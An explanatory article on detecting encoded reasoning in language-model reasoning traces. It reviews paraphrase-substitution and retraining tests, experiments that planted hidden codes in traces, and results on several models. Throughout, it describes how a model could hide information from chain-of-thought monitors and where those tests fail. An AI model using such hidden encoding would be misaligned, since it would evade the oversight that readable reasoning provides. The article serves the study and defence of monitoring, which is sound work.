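# Testing for encoded reasoning: swapping in paraphrased reasoning versus retraining on it

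## What is encoded reasoning, and why would rewording a trace reveal it?

Encoded reasoning occurs when a language model's written text carries information that the model uses but that the text's ordinary meaning does not convey. The information might be in the choice between synonyms, in punctuation or in layout. Researchers look for it with two tests that both begin by rewording the text. The substitution test gives the reworded text to the model that wrote the original and checks the answer. The retraining test trains a model to write text like the reworded version and checks whether it still solves the tasks.

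### What a reasoning trace is for

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought or scratchpad, is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. On a maths problem, it might contain intermediate results, a false start, a correction and a check.

Models do better with a trace because it lets them carry out longer computations. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass, a single run through a fixed stack of layers. A long chain of steps, each needing the result of the one before, will not fit into one pass. But once the model writes down an intermediate result, that result is part of the input to the next pass, and the computation can continue from there.

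Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) illustrate this with a shell game in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. A ball sits under one of five cups, a series of moves rearranges the cups, and the model has to name the cup that hides the ball. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) can track the ball without writing anything down only for a bounded number of moves, so on a long enough series it has to write down the position. Some tasks don't require written steps; for example, a transformer can compute a running total modulo a small number in parallel. But on the tasks developers use to measure reasoning models, removing the intermediate steps removes a substantial fraction of measured capability, according to *Conceptual Steganography* (2026). A trace, or a feature of one, is load-bearing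 if the model would do worse on the task without it.

If a model has to write out some of its reasoning to solve hard problems, an overseer can read that reasoning. Developers search traces, often using a second model, for signs that a model is planning something it should not do. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) describe the hope that a monitor that catches a harmful intention in the trace can stop the model before it acts. Schulz and colleagues also set out an argument from absence. If a harmful plan takes many steps of reasoning that the model cannot manage without writing, and no such steps appear in the trace, then the model is not carrying out that plan, unless the trace contains the reasoning in a form that the overseer does not recognise.

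### A bit stored in a list

Suppose a model solving a maths problem works out that some quantity is even, and it will need that fact forty lines later. It could write "this number is even". Or it could put its next three remarks in a bulleted list, having learned in training to use bullets when the quantity is even and a numbered list when it is odd. Forty lines later, the bullets are still in the model's context, and it treats the quantity as even. The choice of list has stored one bit of information, but the remarks are the same with either list, so a person reading the trace would have no obvious reason to suspect that the format carries information.

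This is encoded reasoning only if the model chooses the list style according to something it has computed, and its later computation depends on that choice. A model that just tends to write bullets isn't encoding anything, and a model that writes bullets for even numbers but never uses them afterward isn't reasoning through its lists. Schulz and colleagues test the second condition in their own experiments by corrupting one encoded value and checking whether the error carries forward to later values.

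*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) defines encoded reasoning as the use of steganography to hide relevant intermediate steps in generated text. Steganography is the practice of concealing a message inside something that looks innocent, such as a picture or a letter. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, since a model can come to rely on list styles as it does on any other useful regularity.

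### Hidden messages, illegible reasoning and hidden reasoning

Discussions of the subject often run together three behaviours that Schulz and colleagues take care to separate.

In *steganographic messaging*, a model passes on information it already has. For example, it might record numbers from its prompt in the pattern of bold and italic words in a reply about something else, without doing any calculations with them.

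In *openly illegible reasoning*, a model reasons step by step in an undisguised format that a reader cannot follow. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) give a small example of something close to this in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They trained a model to track a sequence of coin flips while writing "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails.

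In *steganographic reasoning*, a model works through a problem step by step inside text that looks like an ordinary answer to an unrelated question. It has to hide each intermediate value in that text and then use it in the next step.

Researchers use the term "encoded reasoning" inconsistently. Schulz and colleagues reserve it for openly illegible reasoning, Roger and Greenblatt use it for concealed reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues use "steganographic" and "encoded" interchangeably. Under the broad definition, the text carries information that the model uses and the reader misses. This includes both illegible and concealed reasoning but excludes pure messaging. The list example also fits, though it is milder than the full disguise because the trace really is about the maths problem, and the hidden information is about the same problem.

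The distinction matters because the three differ greatly in difficulty. Schulz and colleagues trained one mid-sized open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on each of them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. The hidden task was to track a two-valued state over five steps. The model learned the illegible format almost at once and messaging within about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps on steganographic reasoning, its encoding accuracy was still only 69%, where guessing gives 50%, and it was close to guessing from the third value onwards. They hypothesize that the model has to do too much in a single forward pass: recover the previous value, advance the computation, encode the result and write plausible text on another topic. *NEST* (2026), a study of what 34 models can do when prompted, describes a similar need to do two things at once.

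The exception was a cover text made up of attempts to pack weighted items into a knapsack. The same model could choose freely which packings to try, and it learned to reason through those choices within about twenty training steps. GPT-5.5 did this from instructions and examples alone, with 92% accuracy on the hidden task, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any trace. So the ability to pass hidden messages is weak evidence that a model can reason in hidden form, but some models can do so when the cover text makes it easy.

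Reading a trace more closely does not settle whether it contains encoded reasoning. Anwar and colleagues point out that text with concealed content can look entirely normal, and strange text can be a harmless by-product of training. As an example of strange text, they cite a passage from OpenAI's o3 with very odd word choices, which might be an attempt at encoding or might be harmless.

### Why a model might learn this unasked

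The idea that ordinary training could produce such codes goes back at least to Ray's August 2022 forum post, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*. Ray's argument relies on two facts. Language offers many ways to express the same content ("I'm hungry", "I could use a snack"), and readers ignore the differences. Training also favours whatever improves the score. Suppose a model writes many traces, the developers keep the ones that led to success, and the model trains on those. At first, the choice among equivalent wordings is random. Some wordings will happen to correlate with information relevant to the task, the traces containing them will succeed slightly more often, and further training will strengthen the correlation.

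Some commenters were unconvinced. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model's habits, and one objection was that this penalty applies to odd wording as well as odd content. Since models have very firm habits of grammar, passing information along by changing the content might even incur a smaller penalty. Ray replied that the penalty for hiding information is smallest where the model already found several wordings about equally likely. Another commenter asked a more basic question, which was why a model would hide a useful fact when it could write it down and use it.

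Roger and Greenblatt explain why a model might learn to encode its reasoning. Training usually rewards correct answers, but it may also penalise some of the steps that lead to them, because they make the response too long or are not what the user expects to see. A model under both pressures benefits from still using those steps without writing them out visibly. Skaf and colleagues add that pressure from customers or regulators may lead developers to train away visible signs of harmful intent in traces.

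In 2023 it was still an open question whether a model could use such a code at all, and Roger and Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, built a small demonstration. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo political questions together with a biography of the user, and fine-tuned it to give the answer the user would agree with. The biography revealed the user's politics only indirectly, by giving their birth year and saying that they liked (or disliked) the president elected when they were a certain age. To work out the user's politics, the model had to add the age to the birth year and recall who won that year's election, which it could not do reliably when answering directly.

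Roger and Greenblatt then assigned a different opening sentence to each of the 18 possible elections, from 1952 to 2020. For 1972 it was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand". They used 2,000 examples to train the model to write the sentence for the right election before answering. The sentence looks like filler but encodes the result of the addition (a choice among 18 sentences can carry a little over four bits), and the model's answers matched the user's views significantly more often than direct answers did. A control model, trained to begin with one of the 18 sentences picked at random, did no better than answering directly, so the gain came from the match between sentence and election, not from the extra words. In two of six training runs, the model failed to learn to use the code accurately.

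Humans designed and taught this code. Reinforcement learning is the larger worry, because the model trains on its own output and can settle into behaviour that is very rare in human writing if that behaviour earns reward. Roger and Greenblatt compare this to AlphaGo, which learned to play Go better than the humans whose games it had trained on.

Schulz and colleagues note that both messaging and openly illegible reasoning have emerged in experiments that used reinforcement learning against a monitor, but nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They suggest three possible reasons: developers put little direct pressure on traces, models have limited control over what they write there, and the skill is hard to learn. However, in one of their runs, which used the knapsack cover and rewarded only the final answer, the large model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B started using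 the code on its own and reached 100% accuracy by step 30. The prompt had described the code, so the model did not have to invent one, but no part of the reward was for using it.

### Rewording as a test

The first comment under Ray's post proposed a countermeasure in which another model rewrites the reasoning in a different form, keeping the meaning as close as possible. This also works as a test, because if a model gains accuracy from information in the wording, changing the wording while keeping the meaning should lower its accuracy.

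In the list example, a paraphraser (a model that rewords a trace while keeping its stated content) might turn every list into bullets, which would keep the three remarks but erase the hidden bit. On problems where the parity matters, the model would then have to work it out again or guess. If the model had instead written "this number is even", the paraphraser might have changed it to "this number is divisible by two", and nothing would be lost. The test works only if the paraphraser destroys the code and preserves everything else, and neither is guaranteed. For instance, *Conceptual Steganography* describes codes in high-level patterns of reasoning rather than in the words, which rewording might leave intact.

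The substitution test applies this logic without any training. An experimenter has a paraphraser reword some or all of a trace the model has written, then replaces the original with the new version in the model's context. The model then finishes its reasoning or answers straight away, and the experimenter compares its answers with those it gives after the original trace. Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran an early version in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, rewording the beginning of a trace and letting the model write the rest.

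The retraining test uses distillation, which means training one model to imitate text that another model wrote. The test trains two copies of the base model, the pretrained model before reinforcement learning taught it to reason at length. The experimenter collects traces from the finished reasoning model, has them paraphrased, and distils the originals into one copy and the paraphrases into the other. Each copy then answers new questions, writing its own traces from beginning to end, and the experimenter compares their pass@1, the share of questions answered correctly on a single attempt. If the copy trained on paraphrases does clearly worse, that is evidence of encoded reasoning in the originals.

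Anwar and colleagues attribute this design to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and describe Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to have publicly reported evaluations meant to rule out encoded reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and its card for Claude Mythos Preview both have a section headed "Ruling out encoded content in extended thinking".

The substitution test gives the original model paraphrased reasoning in place of its own. This text is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model trained on or would have written itself, so the model can perform worse even if it never used a code. The retraining test mostly avoids this problem by training a fresh copy of the model to write paraphrased reasoning. However, it measures how well the new copy can reason in paraphrased language, and the experimenter has to infer from that what the original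 model was doing with its own wording.

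## How is a paraphrased trace swapped into the context, and what have such tests found?

In a substitution test, the experimenter first runs the model normally on a question and saves its reasoning trace and answer. The experimenter then puts a paraphrase of the trace into a new context, after the same question, where the model's own reasoning would normally go. The experimenter repeats this for a few hundred questions or more.

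Putting text into the slot for the model's own reasoning is called prefilling. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that the interfaces to proprietary frontier models do not support prefilling reasoning traces. Outside researchers must therefore use open models, though a developer can still run the test on its own models.

The paraphraser's instructions also matter, because a paraphraser that can see the question might improve the reasoning while rewording it, which would hide any damage the rewording causes. Lanham et al. (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, showed the paraphraser only the text to be reworded. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, also showed it the problem, but told it to stop before the final answer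 if the trace had reached one.

### How much of the trace to replace

The simplest variant replaces the whole trace with a paraphrase and asks for the answer. Its serious weakness is that it can miss a code the model has already used by the end of the trace. For example, the model that stored the parity of a number in its choice of bullets might use that parity forty lines later and end its trace with "so the answer is 14". Paraphrasing the whole trace removes the bullets but keeps the 14, and the model copies it, even though it needed the code to reach that answer. Lanham and colleagues decided against paraphrasing whole traces for essentially this reason. Their model almost always stated its answer in the last steps, so it would trivially have given the same answer again.

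Partial replacement avoids this. The experimenter cuts the trace at some point, has everything before the cut reworded, discards everything after it, and lets the model write the rest. If the cut falls between the bullets and the line that needs them, the rewording removes the stored parity before the model can use it. The experimenter doesn't know where a code might sit, so it makes sense to try several cuts. After the cut, though, the model uses its own wording again. If it can recompute the lost value with little computation, it can store it in a new list and use it from there.

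Testers can also reword each chunk of the trace as soon as the model has written it, so that the model always continues from reworded text. Fabien Roger tried this in an exploratory experiment. This method limits encoded reasoning the most, because information stored in one chunk's wording reaches the next only if it survives the paraphrase. But the paraphraser intervenes throughout the trace, and a mistake it makes in an early chunk stays in the context until the end.

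### Accuracy and the original answer

The most direct measure is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, compared between original and paraphrased traces. Accuracy can change little even when many answers change, because some may go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right.

The alternative is to measure the probability that the model repeats its original answer, right or wrong. An experimenter can estimate this by sampling answers and counting matches, or read it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Reading it directly picks up changes too small to alter the answer, such as a fall from 0.99 to 0.97.

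When the model generates part of the trace again, a test that counts matching answers needs a baseline, because models usually sample their reasoning with some randomness. Two runs on the same question can end in different answers even without any paraphrasing.

### Lanham and colleagues' test of a 2023 model

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, used partial replacement on a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. It was not a reasoning model in the current sense, so they ended the prompt with "Let's think step by step" to get it to write out its reasoning. The traces averaged four sentences.

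The questions came from eight multiple-choice sets, including school science, algebra word problems (AQuA) and logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam (LogiQA). The model wrote 100 traces per question. The paraphraser reworded the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and each time the model continued from the reworded part and chose an answer.

On almost all tasks, the model was about as accurate with reworded openings as with the original traces, no matter how much of the trace the paraphraser had changed. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the accuracy the model gained from reasoning was unlikely to come from the particular phrasing.

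Most of the evidence from this test comes from AQuA, where reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On the other seven tasks, the change ranged from a loss of about five points to a gain of about four. If a trace adds only one or two points, a code inside it can't add much more than that, and removing the code would barely change accuracy.

The study also tracked how often the model reached its original answer as the reworded share of the reasoning grew. If the reasoning contains no hidden code, agreement should start low and rise. With only one reworded sentence fixed, the model writes nearly all of the reasoning afresh, so its answer should match the original little more often than the answers from two independent traces match each other. A longer reworded part fixes more of the original argument in place, so agreement should increase.

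If the wording carries information the model needs, rewording the first half corrupts that information, and the model has to work it out again in the second half. A longer reworded part then preserves more of the stated argument but destroys more of the encoded information, so the curve should be flat or even fall.

The curve rose smoothly for most tasks and most trace lengths. AQuA and LogiQA were slight exceptions, because the curve for their six-sentence traces was flatter over the early steps than the curve for shorter traces. Lanham and colleagues argued that any code in these traces was not an important source of accuracy, since accuracy had held up.

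The flat stretch may also have a more ordinary explanation. In a separate experiment that cut traces short and asked for an answer at once, the model depended on the complete trace most on AQuA and LogiQA. On AQuA it seldom settled on its eventual answer before the last two steps. If the opening sentences of an algebra solution do little to determine the answer, keeping them fixed won't raise agreement much, whether or not the wording hides a code.

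This is decent evidence that one 2023 model gained little from the phrasing of its reasoning, provided that paraphrasing would have removed a code. Anwar and colleagues argue that we can't assume it would. The evidence has little bearing on models trained with reinforcement learning to write thousands of words of reasoning.

*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) reports a similar null result for models that answer questions about sound. AF3 and Qwen2.5-Omni almost always gave the same answers after a paraphraser reworded their reasoning. But the models answered from the reworded text, and if it still stated the answer, even a model that had used a code in its original reasoning would be expected to answer consistently.

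### Reasoning models that continue from reworded text

Von Recum and colleagues ran partial replacement on open reasoning models, which write much longer traces. They took 600 olympiad maths problems that all nine of their models had solved, and cut each trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length. A different model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, reworded everything before the cut. The model that had written the trace then continued from the reworded version eight times.

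In a comparison condition, the outside model supplied a single correct reasoning step and left the earlier text unchanged. This shows roughly how much a small amount of text from another model disturbs the tested model when its own earlier wording is still there. The table gives robustness scores on the maths problems, where 1 would mean full recovery.

| Model | Change to the trace | Cut at 10% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 90% |
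|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Reworded up to the cut | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| QwQ-32B | One outside step | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | Reworded up to the cut | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | One outside step | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reworded up to the cut | 0.832 | 0.924 | 0.971 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | One outside step | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.996 |
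| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reworded up to the cut | 0.813 | 0.915 | 0.969 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | One outside step | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Rewording the reasoning did not lower QwQ-32B's score. An unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia lowered it to between 0.77 and 0.85, which shows that the score could fall. Rewording considerably lowered the scores of the R1-Distill models, which learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1. Size doesn't explain the difference, since QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are the same size.

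The R1-Distill models' performance drops most when only the first tenth of the trace is paraphrased, and the drop shrinks as more of the original wording is replaced. This pattern would be odd if the models were losing a code. Some shrinkage is expected, because at 90% the stated reasoning is nearly complete and the model has little left to work out. But a code that mattered this much would have to be mostly in the opening lines, where a model is usually restating the problem and choosing an approach.

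Von Recum and colleagues have a better explanation, which is that the paraphraser removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check". About 15% of sentences in untouched traces expressed doubt, compared with about 7% in the reworded parts. The models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in about 8% of their own sentences. A model that picks up this style after the first tenth of a trace still has 90% of the problem ahead of it and checks itself less. When only that first tenth was reworded, four of the five models also wrote traces roughly 60% shorter, though averaged over all the cut points, two models wrote much longer traces after rewording.

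They also tried putting some doubt back by adding the word "Wait" after the reworded opening. On a set of logic problems, with the cut at 10%, this raised the share of problems that models mostly got right by about three percentage points, averaged across models. This is some support for the explanation, but the effect is small, and adding "Wait" also helped after several of the other disturbances.

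Inaccurate paraphrasing is unlikely to explain all of the drop in scores. GPT-5.1 judged the reworded reasoning equivalent to the original in 93 of 100 sampled maths traces. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored almost 18 points lower after an early rewording than after an outside step, so more than half of that gap would remain even if every faulty paraphrase had led to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 may well have overlooked missing doubt phrases such as "wait", because a trace can contain every logical step without them.

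So some of these models relied on the original wording and did worse without it. But "wait, is that right?" means what it appears to mean, and a monitor would easily understand it. I would not count this as encoded reasoning, and neither do von Recum and colleagues, who treat doubt as a way of recovering from errors.

A model might also notice the swap and change its behaviour because of it. Napa and colleagues tested whether four open reasoning models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) notice such changes. In half of the cases, they had the first half of a trace reworded. They warned the model that someone might have altered its reasoning and asked it to say so if it noticed a change as it continued. The models did about as well as chance. In another experiment, a paraphraser reworded a single step, and the researchers told the models that one step had been reworded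 and asked them to find it. On MMLU-Pro benchmark questions, the models picked the right step only a few percent of the time.

Rewording can affect a model internally even when the model doesn't report the change. Von Recum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of their models, and in later layers these distinguished reworded reasoning from untouched reasoning with 99.6% accuracy.

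### A score based on answer probabilities

None of these studies included a model known to use a code, so they can't show whether the test would have detected it. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained such models and measured them with a score they call paraphrasability.

The score uses whole-trace replacement. The model writes a trace and an answer, and $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the probability it gives that answer after the original trace. GPT-4o-mini then rewords the trace, keeping the meaning and the approximate length, and $p_{\text{para}}$ is the probability of the same answer after the reworded trace. The score is

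$$\text{Paraphrasability} = \frac{\log p_{\text{para}} - \log p_{\text{orig}}}{-\left(\log p_{\text{para}} + \log p_{\text{orig}}\right)}$$

It lies between −1 and 1. A value near zero means rewording made little difference, and a negative value means the answer became less likely.

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the natural logarithms are about −0.105 and −1.204. The numerator is then −1.099, the denominator is 1.309, and the score is about −0.84, which seems reasonable for a model that has lost most of its confidence. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the logarithms are about −0.0101 and −0.0305, and the score is about −0.50. This score is more than half the size of the first, even though the model is still almost certain of its answer.

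This happens because the score depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms. It is −0.50 whenever rewording triples the size of the logarithm, whether the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.125 or from 0.99 to 0.97. The first fall would often change the answer, but the second almost never would. Reasoning models tend to be very sure of their answers by the end of a trace, and the score exaggerates most at such high probabilities, so it would help to see the raw probabilities as well.

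Liu and colleagues pair paraphrasability with two other scores. For necessity, the experimenter tells the model to answer without any reasoning and records the probability of the original answer, $p_{\text{nec}}$:

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{nec}}}{-\left(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{nec}}\right)}$$

For substantivity, the experimenter replaces the trace with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated task, which gives $p_{\text{sub}}$:

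$$\text{Substantivity} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{sub}}}{-\left(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{sub}}\right)}$$

The subtraction is in the opposite order from paraphrasability, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.30 scores +0.84 here. High necessity means the model needs a trace, and high substantivity means it needs this particular trace rather than any text of the same length.

The extra scores help because a paraphrasability near zero is ambiguous. A model that reasons in plain language will have one, and so will a model that ignores its trace altogether. Liu and colleagues expected the following combinations:

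| How the model uses its trace | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning that it relies on | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Encoded reasoning | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Hidden computation while it writes irrelevant text | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| Justification of an answer it already has | Near zero | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

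The paper predicts "high" paraphrasability for encoded reasoning in one passage, but the formula and the paper's table of expectations both give a negative value.

### Trying the score on planted codes

To check these expectations, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on three kinds of puzzle. The model had to find the fewest swaps that make a string of zeros and ones alternate, work out dates and count business days, or find the largest connected block of ones (an "island") in a grid. They chose puzzles on which a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, scored at most 18% without a trace and over 92% with one. These puzzles suit the test much better than most of the 2023 tasks because the trace clearly matters.

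Each planted-code model trained on 5,000 examples from one puzzle, with the reasoning rewritten using a fixed codebook that left the logic unchanged. For the island puzzle, the digits became sea creatures (1 was "minnow", 3 was "tuna", 5 was "shark"), an island became a "reef" and its area a "reef-span". For the calendar puzzle, 2 became "moon" and Monday became "sol-day". A control model trained on the same solutions in plain language. Other models learned to write irrelevant reasoning or to justify an answer given in the prompt.

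The researchers measured all of the models before fine-tuning and at four checkpoints during it. They expressed the change as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Paraphrasability dropped further in the planted-code models than in the control, as expected if those models depended on their codes. The other two scores also worked as intended. Necessity detected the models that justified a given answer, and substantivity detected those that wrote irrelevant reasoning.

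However, the planted-code signal was strongest at early checkpoints and weakened later, most visibly on the island puzzle. This is surprising, since more practice with a code ought to make a model depend on it more, and it is a problem for developers who might run the test on a finished model. Liu and colleagues report that it was hard to teach the codes while keeping accuracy high, which might explain part of the odd behaviour. A model still learning its code may also be easily disrupted by any change to the text and become steadier with practice, in which case some of the early signal would reflect fragility rather than reliance on the code. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring throughout training, which would help detect a signal that fades, but only for someone with access to the earlier checkpoints.

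The raw scores are also very small. When Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash as paraphrasers, the encoded model's average paraphrasability was between −0.020 and −0.048. On a single question, −0.048 corresponds to a fall from 0.90 to about 0.89, or from 0.50 to about 0.47. The standard deviations, at 0.043 to 0.059, were larger than most of the averages. With enough questions, an average this small can still differ reliably from zero, but it is a very small change for a model built to use a code, especially since the score exaggerates small changes.

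The effect may have been small because the paraphraser left much of the code alone. "Minnow" and "tuna" have no obvious synonyms, and the instruction to preserve the meaning favours keeping them. The prompt may also have helped, since it contained the full codebook and a worked example, both in training and when the researchers computed the scores. With the codebook in its prompt, a model could interpret a trace that was partly damaged or had drifted back towards plain language.

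A paraphraser may fail to preserve the meaning of a text it cannot read. For example, the made-up line "the reef at marker tuna has a reef-span of shark" means, in the island code, that the island at index 3 has an area of 5. Without the codebook, the line appears to be about fish, and a paraphraser could reasonably change "shark" to "large predator". That would remove the number and disrupt any later step that needed it.

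When the answer becomes less likely after such a change, the test has in a sense detected the code, because the information was not in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the paraphraser has removed the reasoning itself, much as if it had deleted the digits from a plain solution. A trace in unfamiliar notation could lose its content in the same way without hiding anything. The bullet-list model differs because a paraphraser can keep every stated remark and remove only the extra bit.

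The planted codes are also easy to spot. A reader who saw repeated mentions of minnows in a trace about a grid of zeros and ones would suspect something without running a test. Liu and colleagues have shown that their score can move in the right direction for codes of this kind, but they did not test it on codes hidden in list styles or in the choice between ordinary synonyms. An overseer would need the score most for those less visible codes.

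## How is a model retrained on paraphrased traces, and what have such tests found?

The retraining test doesn't require a model to continue from unfamiliar text, but it takes much more work and compute than the substitution test because the experimenter has to reword thousands of traces and fine-tune at least two models. The experimenter also needs the base model, which developers of proprietary systems rarely release.

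### Making the two copies

The experimenter has the reasoning model solve many problems with known answers, usually in maths, and keeps only the traces that led to a correct answer, to avoid teaching the copies bad reasoning. This selection shouldn't make a code harder to detect, because if the model gains accuracy by storing information in its wording, traces in which this worked will be more common among the successes.

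A paraphraser then rewords every trace. This gives two training sets with the same questions, the same final answers and, if the paraphrases preserve the meaning, the same stated reasoning. One copy of the base model trains on the original traces and another on the paraphrases.

The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. At each position in a trace, the copy predicts the next token from the question and all the text so far, and training adjusts the copy's weights to make the actual token more likely. If $q$ is the question, $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the tokens of the trace and answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a copy with weights $\theta$ gives to each token, training reduces

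$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid q, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A copy can learn a code this way without any description of it. When a copy is trained on the original traces of the model that stores parity in its choice of list, it can predict the list style by working out the parity, so training pushes it to do so. A step forty lines later depends on the parity, and the copy can predict that step better by looking back at the list. With enough examples, it learns both to write the code and to read it.

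If the paraphraser has turned every list into bullets, the text no longer supplies the parity, and the copy has to work it out at the later step in a single forward pass, or guess. If it can't do the computation that quickly, it will get some problems wrong that the other copy gets right. (This assumes that the paraphraser makes the lists uniform or random. If it consistently exchanged bullets for numbers, the copy could simply learn the reversed code.)

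Both copies then answer new questions with no paraphraser involved, and the experimenter compares their accuracy:

$$\Delta = \text{pass@1}_{\text{original}} - \text{pass@1}_{\text{paraphrased}}$$

$\Delta$ should be positive if the original model relied on a code that the paraphraser removed. It will also be positive if the paraphraser garbled the maths or wrote in a style that is hard for the base model to imitate.

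### Why the copies start from the base model

A simpler test would fine-tune the reasoning model on paraphrases of its own traces and check whether it got worse, but this could miss a code the model had already learned. Reinforcement learning would have taught the model both to write the code and to read it, and a short round of fine-tuning could change the style of its traces without removing either skill. The model might continue to store information in some feature of the new style. Its accuracy would then hold up, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had never relied on a code.

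The base model has not been through that reinforcement learning, so it has not learned a code of its own from reward. Most of what it learns about reasoning at length comes from the fine-tuning traces, and only one of the two copies is trained on the original wording. The base model also has the same size and pretrained knowledge as the reasoning model, so it is likely to imitate the traces well.

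A model could learn a code by imitating reasoning text from an earlier model that had developed one. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 partly on reasoning text written by earlier models, and initialised Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour with reasoning transcripts that came largely from Opus 4.5. The retraining test should still work for an inherited code, because it uses the traces that the later model writes, regardless of where the code originated. But the base model must date from before the training on older traces, or both copies might already know the code before retraining.

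Fine-tuning could also be too brief for a copy to learn the code. The copy trained on original traces might learn their general style but miss a subtle pattern in their wording. Neither copy would then use the code, and $\Delta$ would be near zero even though the original model depended on it. To check for this, the experimenter can compare the score of the copy trained on original traces with that of the reasoning model that wrote them. If the copy scores nearly as well, it has probably learned whatever made the original traces effective. If it scores much lower, a small $\Delta$ is only weak evidence that the original model didn't use a code.

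### The first run, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Fabien Roger ran this test at Anthropic and published it in March 2025 in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* He took 10,000 correct maths traces from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a version saved partway through training) and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then fine-tuned the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model on each set of traces.

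The paraphraser took each whole trace as input. To break links between wording and content, it wrote at temperature 1, which keeps the model's normal randomness, and its instructions included rules for standardising the text. The instructions also specified very common formatting, such as plain English and LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting maths. A base model is trained on a great deal of such text, so it should have little trouble imitating it.

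Roger removed a trace and its paraphrase from the experiment if the paraphrase was more than 25% shorter or longer than the original, which happened for about 10% of the traces. A much shorter paraphrase has probably lost some steps, and a much longer one may have gained some. Because he removed both versions, the two copies of the model still trained on the same problems.

He tested the copies on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, with 1,500 evaluations at temperature 1. The copy trained on paraphrases had nearly the same pass@1 as the copy trained on the original traces. Roger's later estimates imply a gap of roughly 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured over $n$ attempts is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about one percentage point if $p$ is 0.8 and $n$ is 1,500, so a gap of 1.4 points between two such measurements could easily be chance.

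The copy trained on original traces also scored only a little below the checkpoint that wrote them, so the fine-tuning seems to have been long enough. Anthropic concluded that encoded reasoning does not play a significant role on MATH.

Roger preferred retraining partly because of an exploratory attempt to paraphrase each chunk as the model wrote it. The interruptions seemed to disrupt the model. Just asking it to divide its thoughts into blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%. Because formatting alone caused such a large drop, the test could not have detected a small effect from encoded reasoning.

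### What the paraphrases looked like

One problem asks for the cosecant of 330°, which is 1 divided by the sine of 330°, or −2. The model reaches −2 in a few lines and then keeps checking it. These extracts from the trace and its paraphrase are in their original order.

| Original trace | Paraphrase |
|---|---|
| "So I need to compute sin 330°." | "This means we need to calculate sin 330°." |
| "First, I'll use the fact that 330° = 360° − 30°." | "Doing angle manipulation: 330° = 360° − 30°" |
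| "Actually, let me double-check this." | "Let's verify this result." |
| "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." | "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation." |
| "Actually, hang on. I'm going to restart from the beginning" | "This is wrong. Let's try something different." |

The paraphraser has standardised the text. It introduces calculations with short labels that begin with "Doing", and it replaces several expressions of hesitation with "This is wrong". If the model had been storing information in its choice between "hang on" and "let me re-think this problem", much of that information would be gone.

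Some of the text hardly changed, though. The sentence that places 330 degrees in the fourth quadrant of the unit circle did not change at all. A code in sentences like that one would have remained in the training data for both copies.

The paraphrase also changes the meaning in places. It turns "Let me double-check this", which expresses doubt, into "this is wrong", which asserts an error. The original model had the correct result, −2, all along, but the paraphrased version repeatedly describes it as wrong.

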